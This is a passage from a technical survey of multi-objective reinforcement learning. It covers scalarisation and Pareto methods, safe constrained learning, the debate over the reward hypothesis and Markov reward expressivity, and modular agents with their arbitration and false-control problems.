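| Comfort of at least 3 | Met | Met | Missed on half the days |

The two methods always agree for a weighted sum but can disagree for the other rules, and C is worth choosing only if each individual day must be balanced. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example, in which one policy averages 1.5 per step on both channels and another averages only 1, yet the first has a utility of zero in every episode.

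Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early arrivals make up for late ones, so the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey counts separately. The individual outcome also matters for a patient who will undergo a treatment only once.

Constraints on averages have the same loophole. With a comfort limit of 3, the robot could follow A on 70 percent of days and B on 30 percent. It would average (7, 3), which meets the limit and delivers far more than C, but it would cause maximum discomfort on most days. The Lagrange method leads towards such mixtures because, for any fixed λ, the agent maximises a weighted sum, and C doesn't maximise any weighted sum.

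Another option, which Mertens, Alegre and colleagues discuss in *It's a matter of timescale* (2026), is to apply u to the rewards at every step and add up the results. This suits harm that occurs immediately, such as an injury from a hard collision, because many light bumps don't add up to one hard collision.

They then built a problem in which several timescales matter at once. Three employees share three toxic tasks over a 30-day month, and harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in one day or 400 in a month. Leaving random variation aside, the most skilled employee absorbs 17.5 a day on the most toxic task, which is under the daily limit but adds up to 525 over the month. If the others take turns on that task, they absorb 28 or 56 in a day, depending on skill, and exceed the daily limit.

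Mertens and colleagues trained an agent for each criterion, and they produced different schedules. The agent scored month by month rotated the employees and kept everyone near 400, but exceeded the limit on some days. The agent scored on its average results protected the two more experienced employees and overexposed the third. The agent scored day by day mostly left people on the tasks that matched their skill. A fourth agent, trained on all three criteria multiplied together, gave the least skilled employee the most toxic task even more often. The utility functions may have contributed to this because they flatten out far beyond the limit, so exposing an overexposed person further lowers the utility by almost nothing. Each agent used a different learning algorithm and the team ran only three random seeds, so the experiment illustrates the conflict between the criteria but doesn't measure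 it well.

Judging whole episodes also makes learning harder. Suppose that by noon the robot has earned 4 points for parcels and none for comfort. Under the minimum rule, it should spend the afternoon on comfort. If it had earned 4 for comfort and none for parcels, it should spend the afternoon on parcels, even from the same corridor with the same battery charge. The prediction error of ordinary reinforcement learning relies on past rewards being irrelevant to the best next step. Hayes and colleagues show that this is no longer true when u is non-linear, because u(past + future) is generally not equal to u(past) + u(future). The usual fix is to include the rewards collected so far in the state, which gives the agent many more states to learn about.

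### Learning many policies and choosing later

All this assumes that the designers know their utility function before training, but often they don't. Hayes and colleagues describe a reservoir that has to supply farms without flooding the shore. The people affected disagree about priorities and would struggle to express them as weights, but they could choose between finished plans. In other cases, preferences change after training, for example when a new government revises its military purchasing. In both situations, it makes sense to learn many policies first and choose between them later.

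The natural set to learn is the Pareto front, which consists of all the policies that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every channel and better on at least one. If A, B and C are the only options, all three are on the front. If the robot may flip coins to choose and only averages count, C drops off because (5, 5) dominates it.

In that second case the agent can learn a much smaller set of policies. Hayes and colleagues explain that it needs only those that are best for some weighted sum, because random mixtures of them can produce every point on the front. Here A and B are enough. But patients would object to a medicine chosen at random, and no town would accept a small chance that the dam gates open and drain the reservoir. When random mixtures are unacceptable, as in these cases, the agent has to find policies like C directly.

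The two main ways to learn many policies are outer-loop methods, which run a single-policy algorithm repeatedly with different weights, and inner-loop methods, which learn many policies in one run. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compared them in two small environments, averaging results over ten random seeds. Its outer-loop agents used Q-learning with either a weighted sum or the Tchebycheff distance. Its inner-loop agent used Pareto Q-learning, which chooses actions using measures such as Pareto dominance instead of weights.

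In the first environment, Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine trades off the value of a treasure against the number of steps needed to reach it. The front contains ten known solutions and curves inwards, so most of them are in the same position as policy C. Shah and Jeewa trained each outer-loop method with 11 weightings.

| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
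| Tchebycheff distance | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

The weighted sum found only the two extremes, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one, as the theory predicts. These two solutions alone achieve 97 percent of the maximum hypervolume, a standard measure of how much of the space of possible scores a set of solutions covers. A comparison that reported only hypervolume would therefore make the methods look nearly equivalent.

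The Tchebycheff result is more surprising, since that rule can in principle favour balanced policies. Shah and Jeewa suspect that both rules are biased towards certain regions of the front, and they saw both lose solutions found earlier in training. Another likely cause is that, at each step, the agent applied the rule only to its estimates of future reward and ignored the reward it had already collected.

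In the second environment, Four-Room, the agent collects three kinds of object, and the true Pareto front is unknown. With 64 weightings, the weighted sum found more solutions than the Tchebycheff distance (12 against 9 in the results table, but 14 against 11 in the text). The study could not include Pareto Q-learning in this comparison because the table that stores its estimates would have been too large. The study therefore supports inner-loop learning on a small problem, but does not test whether the advantage carries over to larger ones.

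### Staying within limits while learning

An agent that tries many policies may do harm before it finds a good one. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, address this by combining a constraint with a smoothed Tchebycheff distance. They argue that treating safety as one more objective to weigh does not in general guarantee safety, because the result depends on the weights the user chooses. Their method instead limits expected costs and optimises the remaining objectives among the policies that respect those limits. The Pareto front of these safe policies includes the safe policies on the ordinary front, as well as any that are dominated only by unsafe policies.

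The smoothed distance includes every channel's shortfall, with the largest counting most, so it can distinguish between policies whose largest shortfalls are equal. Li and colleagues prove that any choice of positive weights leads to a policy on the safe front, and that each policy on the front can be reached with some choice of weights. The proof assumes the agent can choose actions at random.

The algorithm needs a known policy that is safe with some margin, such as a cautious rule-based controller for a car. It overestimates rewards where it has little data, which encourages exploration, and uses the highest plausible estimate of costs. Before each episode, it chooses at random between the safe policy and a new candidate. Suppose the cost limit is 5, the safe policy has an expected cost of 2, and the candidate's expected cost might be as high as 8. The algorithm runs the safe policy with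 probability (8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = 0.5, which keeps the overall expected cost at or below 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.

With high probability, this keeps the expected cost within the limits in every training episode and for the final policy. The bound on the gap between the final policy and the best safe one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of episodes, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes. The bound also grows quickly as the known safe policy gets closer to the limits. A second version of the algorithm explores safely once, without knowing the user's preferences, and can then compute a safe policy for any weights without further trials.

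If the designers know a safe policy but not its costs, the algorithm can measure them first and keep the full guarantee. If they don't know a safe policy, the agent may break the limits while it searches for one, but the total violation stays below a constant however long training continues.

The guarantee applies to expected cost, which is averaged over the random choice between the two policies. In the example, the candidate could have an average cost of 8 when it runs, and the algorithm would still be within its limit of 5. This is the coin-flip problem again, so designers who need every episode to be safe require a stronger guarantee. Li and colleagues prove their results for environments with finitely many states and actions, and report no experiments.

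## Could a single reward do the same work?

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, the hypothesis that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives. If Sutton is right, the reward vectors and utility functions of the previous section are convenient but not necessary, because some scalar reward could always replace them.

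David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in their 2021 paper "Reward is enough", arguing that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce intelligence, including perception, language and social skill. In one of their examples, an agent earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help.

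The reply by Vamplew and eleven co-authors began a dispute that conflates three questions: whether a scalar reward exists that expresses a given goal, whether a designer could write it down, and whether an agent would learn well from it. Most of the theorems concern the first question, but a reward that exists may still be useless to a designer or a learner.

### The reply to "Reward is enough"

Silver and his co-authors accept that an agent may have several objectives, but argue that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them. Vamplew and colleagues object that fixed weights miss some good trade-offs. For example, no weights give the highest weighted score to Policy C, the slow robot in the previous section that scored 4 on both channels.

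A defender of scalar reward can answer that the reward need not be a fixed weighted sum. The robot's program could keep separate tallies for parcels and comfort, and give a reward equal to any change in the lower one. If the robot has 4 points for parcels and none for comfort, the next comfort point raises the minimum from 0 to 1 and earns a reward of 1, while another parcel point earns nothing. Over the day, these rewards add up to the lower of the two final scores, so an agent that maximises their undiscounted total follows the minimum rule. This reward is a single number and favours C, but it depends on earlier steps as well as the latest one, and the program has to keep the two channels separate to compute it.

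The reply's second argument is that a vector reward lets an agent adapt quickly when its goals change, while an agent that receives only the total reward has no basis for adapting. A single-reward design can respond by treating the change as part of the environment. If priorities change often during training and the agent can observe which ones currently apply, the single reward will favour a policy that responds to them. This works only for the kinds of change that occur in training. A vector reward helps when existing channels are given new weights, but not when a new goal has no channel.

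Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution optimises for reproductive fitness alone, but the animals it has produced pursue food, water, company and sex. Even salt involves several signals, from taste receptors, ingestion and detectors that monitor the blood. Some brain regions may convert different rewards into a common currency, but the rewards' relative values keep changing, because food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one.

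A single reward can also produce the changing exchange rate, which weakens it as evidence for several rewards. The drive-reduction rule in the previous section makes food worth more to a hungry animal, and its output is one number, the fall in total drive. The rule only requires the state to include the body's condition. Vamplew and colleagues make a better argument, based on time. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and they argue that a single signal can't combine rewards that matter over such different periods. A theorem about discount factors, described below, gives this argument some support.

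The two sides also disagree about which problem is the general one. Silver and colleagues regard multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar is the special case, because it is a vector of length one. Greater generality has drawbacks, however. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective by the policy rankings each can express. They found none that was both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques, and they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general. Vamplew and colleagues also note that games with several pay-offs per player may have no Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, whereas every ordinary finite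 game has one.

### The conditions for a scalar reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries that produce different histories with given probabilities. They then ask when a Markov reward can reproduce those preferences. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the latest step and not on anything earlier. Five axioms decide the matter:

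- Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the goal favours one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity. If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
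- Temporal indifference. Putting the same step t in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They hold exactly when there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks all the lotteries correctly. In terms of u, the fifth axiom is

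u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Now let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set its utility to 0. The equation becomes

u(t then A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A)

If u(t) is the reward for step t, this is the recursion from the start of the report, in which value is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal satisfies the five axioms if and only if it can be expressed by a Markov reward whose discount factor may vary from step to step. They also formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

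If only the fifth axiom fails, a scalar reward still exists, but it must depend on earlier steps as well as the current one. The designer can define the reward for each step as the change in utility it causes, given everything before it. The running tally for the minimum rule works this way.

The non-linear rules of the previous section therefore fall into two groups. When designers apply a utility function to each episode and then average the results, the first four axioms hold, so a scalar reward with enough memory can express the goal. If they average the results first and then apply the function, independence generally fails, and when it does, no scalar reward can express the goal, however much memory it has.

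### A constraint that breaks two axioms

Constraints on averages belong to the second group. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, put them forward as a challenge to Sutton, and Bowling and colleagues responded with a small example. An agent acts twice, choosing L or R each time. For concreteness, let it be a taxi that turns left or right, with r₁ as its earnings and r₂ as its safety score. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives these totals:

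| History | Total r₁ | Total r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise average earnings as long as the average safety score is at least 0. Let A be an even chance of RL or RR, and let B be LL for certain. Then mix each of them half and half with RR:

| Lottery | Average r₁ | Average r₂ | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
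| B | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half A, half RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

A is preferred to B because B breaks the limit. After the mixing, both lotteries meet the limit and the one containing B yields more reward, so the preference reverses, which violates the independence axiom.

The goal violates continuity too. Keep A, and compare it with an even chance of LR or RR, which averages 0 on both rewards, and with LR for certain, which breaks the limit. The even chance ranks between the other two. But any gamble between A and LR that gives LR some probability, however small, has an average safety score below 0, so it is worse than the even chance. With no probability of LR, the gamble is simply A, which is better. There is no break-even point. (The published example has RR where this one has LR, which can't be right, since RR meets the limit in the paper's own table.)

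Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of a goal. A critic could equally conclude that their notion is too narrow, because engineers set limits like this all the time. The theorem is compatible with either view. Still, this particular limit may not be one that anyone wants. Under A, half of all trips have a safety score of −1, which is the loophole in averaged limits from the previous section. A finite penalty for each unsafe trip would apply to trips individually, and it satisfies independence and continuity.

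### Goals that resist comparison

Completeness excludes goals whose parts have no common measure. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis as the field's third dogma, though they concede that "dogma" is too harsh a word for it. Abel also helped prove the five-axiom theorem. The paper draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may not be comparable, such as happiness and justice. Its everyday example is a walk on the beach and a breakfast, which have no obvious common measure.

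Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds a small bonus, while someone who can't compare them may remain undecided even after the bonus. A scalar reward can represent indifference by giving both options the same value, but it can't represent an inability to compare them.

A vector reward can represent incomplete preferences because it leaves some pairs of policies unranked. But the robot still has to act, and once its designers choose a utility function to decide between those policies, every pair is ranked again. The vector lets them postpone the comparison, perhaps until they can inspect finished policies. Abel and colleagues want researchers to know what they assume when they write a reward function and to stay open to other ways of expressing goals, but they do not ask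 the field to give up reward.

### What a Markov scalar cannot rank

The five axioms are hard to check in practice. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead proved results about specific kinds of task. They considered tasks with several Markov rewards and a rule that ranks all policies by their scores on those rewards. They showed that a single Markov reward can give the same ranking, in the same environment and with the same discount factor, only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the original rewards.

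Their theorem rules out most of the other methods in the previous section, apart from degenerate cases:

| Rule | When a Markov scalar can match it |
|---|---|
| Lexicographic order | All rewards that distinguish between policies rank them identically or in exactly opposite order |
| Minimum | One channel is never higher than any other, whatever the policy |
| Constraint | Every policy meets the limit, none exceeds it, or both channels rank policies identically |

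The result depends on requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate concede that if the designer only wants one particular policy to come out best, some Markov reward can achieve this, provided the policy is deterministic and does not change over time. For policy C, the designer could reward the robot for doing whatever C would do, but this requires knowing C in advance. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the mediocre ones correctly.

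Skalse and Abate prove a similar result about risk. A cautious designer may prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution with a curved function of the total reward. Skalse and Abate show that no new Markov reward can produce that curve. If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their totals can differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. The result can fail if the designer considers only the trajectories that are possible in one known environment.

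Their last class of tasks concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, the delivery robot may be instructed to make sure it can always get back to its charger. In any one building, an ordinary reward can capture this by penalising every state from which the robot can't reach the charger. No single reward does so in every building, because those states depend on the building, including which doors are locked.

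Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, replaces rankings with a simpler test, in which the designer sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable. Suppose the robot alternates for ever between a north and a south corridor, and should drive fast in exactly one of them. Its value under any scalar Markov reward is a contribution from the north corridor plus one from the south, and each depends only on the speed there. Hence

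V(fast, fast) + V(slow, slow) = V(fast, slow) + V(slow, fast)

If both acceptable policies scored above some threshold and both unacceptable ones scored below it, the two sides could not be equal, so no scalar Markov reward separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones.

Two rewards can do this. In Miura's solution, one reward gives +1 for each fast passage and must total at least 2, and the other gives −1 for each fast passage and must total at least −8. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always driving fast scores 10 and −10, which breaks the second limit. Always driving slowly scores 0 on both rewards, which breaks the first limit. Driving fast in only one corridor scores about 5 and −5, which satisfies both limits.

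Miura proves that such a list of rewards and limits exists exactly when no unacceptable policy visits states and takes actions with the same discounted frequencies as any random mixture of acceptable policies. For deterministic policies, it is enough that no acceptable policy has the same frequencies as an unacceptable one, and the list never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies. In the corridor example, the second reward is the first with its sign reversed, so it carries no new information. The pair succeeds because it sets a limit on each side. A single scalar reward with a short memory would also succeed if it gave 1 whenever the robot's speed differed from its speed in the last corridor.

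### Goals with different time horizons

Even a plain weighted sum can fail if the goals discount the future differently. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two values:

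| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. But the agent faces the same table the next morning, so it plays again, and again the day after, and ends up following the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose each goal satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and is consistent over time, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's choices match tomorrow's preferences. The combined goal should have the same properties, take every separate goal into account, and be indifferent between options whenever all the separate goals are. The method of combining them should also work for any set of goals. No method meets all these conditions in an environment with at least three policies,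 none of which is a mixture of the other two. The combined goal's discount factor would have to equal that of each separate goal, which is impossible when they differ. If they are all equal, the weighted sum works.

Letting the weights depend on history solves this problem. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's own discount factor. On the second morning, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. One more day of play followed by work is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, and working forever is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent goes to work. The combined reward is no longer Markov, although each goal's own reward is.

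This only partly supports Vamplew and colleagues' argument about pain and hunger. A Markov scalar reward cannot in general combine goals with different horizons, but storing one extra number per goal makes it possible with a scalar reward. Pitis also notes a drawback of this consistency: the first day's preferences govern every later day. As a compromise, Pitis suggests letting the influence of past preferences fade. In one test, the agent's preference gradually shifted towards playing once every ten days. With slow fading, the agent played once, worked for 14 days and then settled into the new pattern. Judged by the first day's preferences, this had a value of 3.105, against a maximum of 3.200.

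### Writing the reward down and learning from it

A single reward is enough in many of these cases if the program has memory, but someone has to design that memory. A program that stored its entire history would need far too many states. With 10 states, 2 actions and a history of 20 steps, Pitis's growth estimate gives on the order of 12²⁰ states, or about 4 × 10²¹. Pitis's stored weights and the robot's two tallies avoid this growth because they record only what matters about each goal. To choose what to store, the designer has to know the separate goals.

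Bowling and colleagues give a procedure for building a reward from preferences that satisfy the axioms. It sorts short histories from worst to best, then finds break-even gambles to determine how far apart they are. With 1,000 possible observation-action pairs, there are about 2,000 histories to sort, so a person would have to make some 20,000 comparisons consistently before the gambles begin.

Vamplew and colleagues therefore argue that even if a scalar reward exists, designers will usually find it easier to specify several rewards. An observer can describe a squirrel as maximising a reward called "survival", but that description doesn't help an engineer design a reward that would make a robot behave like a squirrel. Szepesvári also thinks that the problems people want to solve are more often than not easiest to specify with multiple objectives. This is a judgement from experience, not a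 theorem, and a designer with a list of rewards must still decide how to trade them off.

The expressivity theorems address which goals rewards can express, not how quickly an agent can learn from them. A robot that received one accurate score at the end of each year would have an accurate statement of its goal but almost nothing to learn from. Vamplew and colleagues cite work in which agents benefited when designers split a main reward into several that correlated with it.

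### One outer reward, many inner signals

The two sides may be compatible, since evolution selects for a single criterion, reproductive success, yet produced animals that learn from many signals. A nutrient's benefit may take days to appear and years to affect reproduction, but a taste receptor responds at once, so an animal that finds the nutrient pleasant can learn from a single meal.

An artificial agent might similarly develop its own inner rewards while pursuing one outer reward. Silver and his co-authors argue that an agent could acquire multi-objective abilities this way. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this is conceivable but object on practical grounds. The agent would have to modify its own internal structure, so they think it makes more sense for designers to build in the useful signals they can already identify.

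Evolution supports Silver and his co-authors' view of what a single criterion can eventually produce, and Vamplew and colleagues' view of what an individual learner needs. But evolution took vast numbers of animals and many generations, and a designer who copies it also gives up control over which inner signals emerge. Evolution selects for reproduction, for example, but animals often have no notion of it as a goal.

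## What happens when each reward has its own learner?

A modular agent gives each reward channel its own learner, called a module. All the modules observe the agent's action, but each receives only its own reward and learns its own action values Q. An arbiter compares the modules' values and picks one action for the agent.

The main argument for this design is that small problems are easier to learn than large ones. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives the example of a rabbit on a 5 × 5 grid that has to find food and avoid a wolf. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be on any of 25 squares, so a single learner faces 25³ = 15,625 states. A food module can ignore the wolf and a wolf module can ignore the food, so each faces only 25² = 625 states.

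*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses a modular model of human walking because each extra subtask adds to the computation a modular model needs but multiplies what a single learner needs. It analyses the routes of 25 people who were told to follow a path through a virtual room and, in some trials, also to collect targets or avoid obstacles. The model estimated a separate reward and discount factor for each subtask, and predicted the routes with high accuracy.

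### How the arbiter chooses

Suppose the delivery robot finds a crowd in the main corridor. It can push through, take a side corridor or wait, and its three modules value these actions as follows.

| Module | Main corridor | Side corridor | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Battery | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| People | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Sum | 11 | 14 | 12 |

An arbiter that adds up the values picks the side corridor. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars described this design in 2003 as Q-decomposition. It is also called greatest-mass learning, because the arbiter picks the action with the largest total.

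If each module instead votes for its highest-valued action, the main corridor wins by two votes to one, although it is the worst option for the people in it. Simple voting does not account for how much each module would gain or lose.

W-learning, a method from the 1990s, gives control to the module with the most to lose. Each module has a weight W, the difference between the value it expects from the action it ranks first and the value it gets from the action the agent takes. Suppose the parcel module is in control at first, so the robot would take the main corridor. The people module would get 0 instead of 7, so its weight rises to 7 and it takes over. The robot now waits, so the parcel module loses 4 and the battery module loses 2. Both losses are less than 7, so the people module stays in control. In practice, the modules learn these losses by observing what happens when another module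 is in control. W-learning can never pick the side corridor here because no module ranks it first, even though no module would lose more than 2 if the robot went that way.

Summing and W-learning both depend on the scale of the rewards. If a programmer multiplied the parcel module's values by ten, both methods would send the robot into the crowd. Voting would be unaffected, but it has the weakness described above. Simpkins and Isbell cite a 2006 proof, based on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections, that when there are three or more actions, no arbiter can do all of these at once: handle every possible set of modules, respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant alternatives, ignore scale and avoid giving one module permanent control.

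Simpkins and Isbell tested the scale problem with the rabbit. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, the summing agent settled at a lower score. They then trained an arbiter that had its own reward and learned which module to follow in each state, and its score did not drop. The comparison favours the arbiter because its reward was the score they used to judge both agents. This solution also requires someone to write a single reward for the whole agent, which is the task that separate rewards were supposed to make easier.

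### The false-control problem

Summing has a deeper flaw when the modules use ordinary Q-learning. Suppose the agent can act now, which gives one module 6 and the other nothing. Or it can wait, and later give 4 to one module or 4 to the other, but not both. With no discounting, the modules calculate:

| Action | First module | Second module | Sum | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
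| Wait | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The agent waits and loses 2 points. Q-learning values an action on the assumption that the best possible choices will follow it, and each module applies this assumption to its own reward. In effect, both modules count on controlling the later choice. The sum of their separate maxima is always at least as large as the maximum of their sum:

sum over i of max Qᵢ(next state, any action) ≥ max over actions of the sum of Qᵢ(next state, action)

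The two sides are equal only if some action is best for every module, so the error appears exactly where the modules disagree.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that an agent with this flaw may wait for ever. Suppose it can reach either of two goals immediately, each worth 4 to a different module, and the episode ends when it reaches one. With γ = 0.9, going to a goal scores 4, while standing still scores 0.9 × 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.2. The same calculation applies at the next step, so the agent never moves. The paper compares the agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between food and water. A coin flip would solve the donkey's problem, which is a tie, but it wouldn't help the agent, because its estimates favour standing still over either goal.

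They observed this in Pac-Boy, a simple maze game with fruit, two ghosts and a separate module for each possible fruit location. With γ = 0.9, the agent went to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4, it played almost perfectly. The error arises in the credit for later choices, which a low discount factor reduces. In the two-goal example, standing still would score only 3.2. But a low discount factor also makes the agent short-sighted, because a fruit five steps away is worth only about 0.01. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the agent could no longer detect distant fruit.

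### Learning values for the policy the agent follows

The remedy is for each module to value the choices that the whole agent will actually make. An algorithm called Sarsa does this by replacing the maximum in the Q-learning update with the value of the agent's next action:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γQᵢ(next state, next action) − Qᵢ(state, action)

In the first example, the agent will later give 4 to one module and nothing to the other. Whichever module gets the 4, the two values for waiting now add up to 4, so the agent acts immediately and gets 6.

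Laroche and colleagues prove that if every module observes the full state and estimates the value of the arbiter's best action, the summed values converge to those of an optimal agent. In Pac-Boy, their version of this method was nearly optimal with γ = 0.9. It also outperformed the short-sighted agent when the noise in its rewards had a hundred times the variance.

The guarantee holds only if the rabbit's food module can predict when the arbiter will make the rabbit run, so the module has to see the wolf. It then faces 15,625 states again, which removes much of the appeal of using modules. The Pac-Boy modules had only partial views and still learned well, so the method can work without the guarantee.

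Each module's values also depend on the agent's current priorities. In *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, Mahajan and Seymour (2025) simulated an agent that learned about two juices, and which juice was more valuable kept changing. While the agent pursued the second juice, its estimates for the first got worse, because they now reflected a policy that rarely led to the first juice. When priorities changed back, the agent had to relearn them. Q-learning modules avoid this interference because each one estimates the value of its own best policy, whatever the agent is doing.

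A third possibility is for each module to assume that the agent will act at random from the next step on. In the act-or-wait example, each module then values waiting at 2, and the values again sum to the correct 4. The modules don't need to predict the arbiter's choices, so they can keep their small state spaces. But assuming random future actions makes the agent too cautious near danger. Laroche and colleagues note that it would avoid crossing a bridge, for example, because a random walker might fall off.

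The best-known success of modular agents used this method. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues split the score of the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man into a separate reward for each pellet, fruit and ghost. Their agent learned close to 1,800 value functions, each over roughly a thousand states, while the whole game had about 10⁷⁷ states. They compared its scores with those of humans and of A3C, a standard single-reward algorithm.

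| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, given object positions | 2,423 | 589 |

The program extracted the positions of objects from the screen before learning began. A3C scored poorly with almost the same inputs, so this alone doesn't explain the result. But van Seijen and colleagues also built in other knowledge, including the weight on each type of object and a separate value function for each location in the maze, so the scores don't show how much splitting the reward helped. In a simpler fruit-collecting task, which provides a cleaner test, the split reward performed clearly better than a single reward in an identical network.

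Ms. Pac-Man also showed that differences in scale between modules can cause problems. At first the agent reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. When only a few pellets remained, the ghost modules' values outweighed the rest, and the agent became too cautious to finish the level. Rescaling the modules that scored points solved this.

### Composing values with a soft maximum

Mahajan and Seymour propose a way for modules to learn independently and still combine correctly. They first show that summing the values from separate Q-learning modules can misvalue options, using a two-step choice between paths that yield different amounts of two juices. With equal weights, the left path is worth 3.5 and the right path 4.5, but the summed Q-values are 5 for both.

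Their solution changes the agent's objective. The agent now pays a penalty for departing from a default policy, such as choosing at random, and a setting called τ (a temperature here, not a tolerance) controls the size of the penalty. Under this objective, the value of a state is a soft maximum of its action values:

V(state) = τ log [sum over actions of P₀(action) × e^(Q(state, action)/τ)]

P₀ is the probability of each action under the default policy. The arbiter combines the modules' values with the same kind of formula, using a weight wᵢ for each module:

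Q(state, action) = τ log [sum over i of wᵢ × e^(Qᵢ(state, action)/τ)]

The false-control problem arises because summing maxima gives a different result from taking the maximum of a sum. Here both steps are weighted averages of exponentials, so their order makes no difference. In the earlier example, with τ = 1, equal weights and a random default policy, acting now scores 5.3 and waiting scores 3.3, so the agent correctly acts now.

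The guarantee is exact only for problems in which, roughly, the goals share the same dynamics and differ only in their final rewards. The combined goal also differs from a weighted sum. Rewards of 4 and 0 combine to 3.3, while rewards of 3 and 3 combine to 3, so the agent prefers the lopsided outcome. With an equal-weight average, the lopsided outcome would score 2 and the balanced one 3, so the agent would prefer the balanced one. Mahajan and Seymour acknowledge the difference and report that their rule can fit human behaviour poorly when people are explicitly trying to maximise a weighted sum.

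They also tested the method in a grid of four rooms with three goals, where the goal that mattered changed every 1,000 episodes. Soft-maximum modules collected more reward than Q-learning or Sarsa modules. Each episode ended when the agent reached any goal, so the experiment tested how well the agent switched between goals rather than how well it balanced them.

### One network against four

The most direct comparison between modular and single-reward agents comes from Dulberg and colleagues. Their agent moved around a small grid world with four resources, each concentrated around a different location. It had an internal level for each resource, which started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. At every step, each level fell by 0.004 and rose by the amount of its resource at the agent's new position. The resources never ran out, but if the agent stayed with one, its other levels would fall.

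The single-reward agent had one neural network, trained on the fall in total drive. The modular agent had four, each trained on the drive from one level, and an arbiter summed their values. Both agents saw the resources in the surrounding 3 × 3 squares and all four internal levels. Each had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and had to learn within a single run of 30,000 steps. Dulberg and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5 for both agents because it worked best for the single network.

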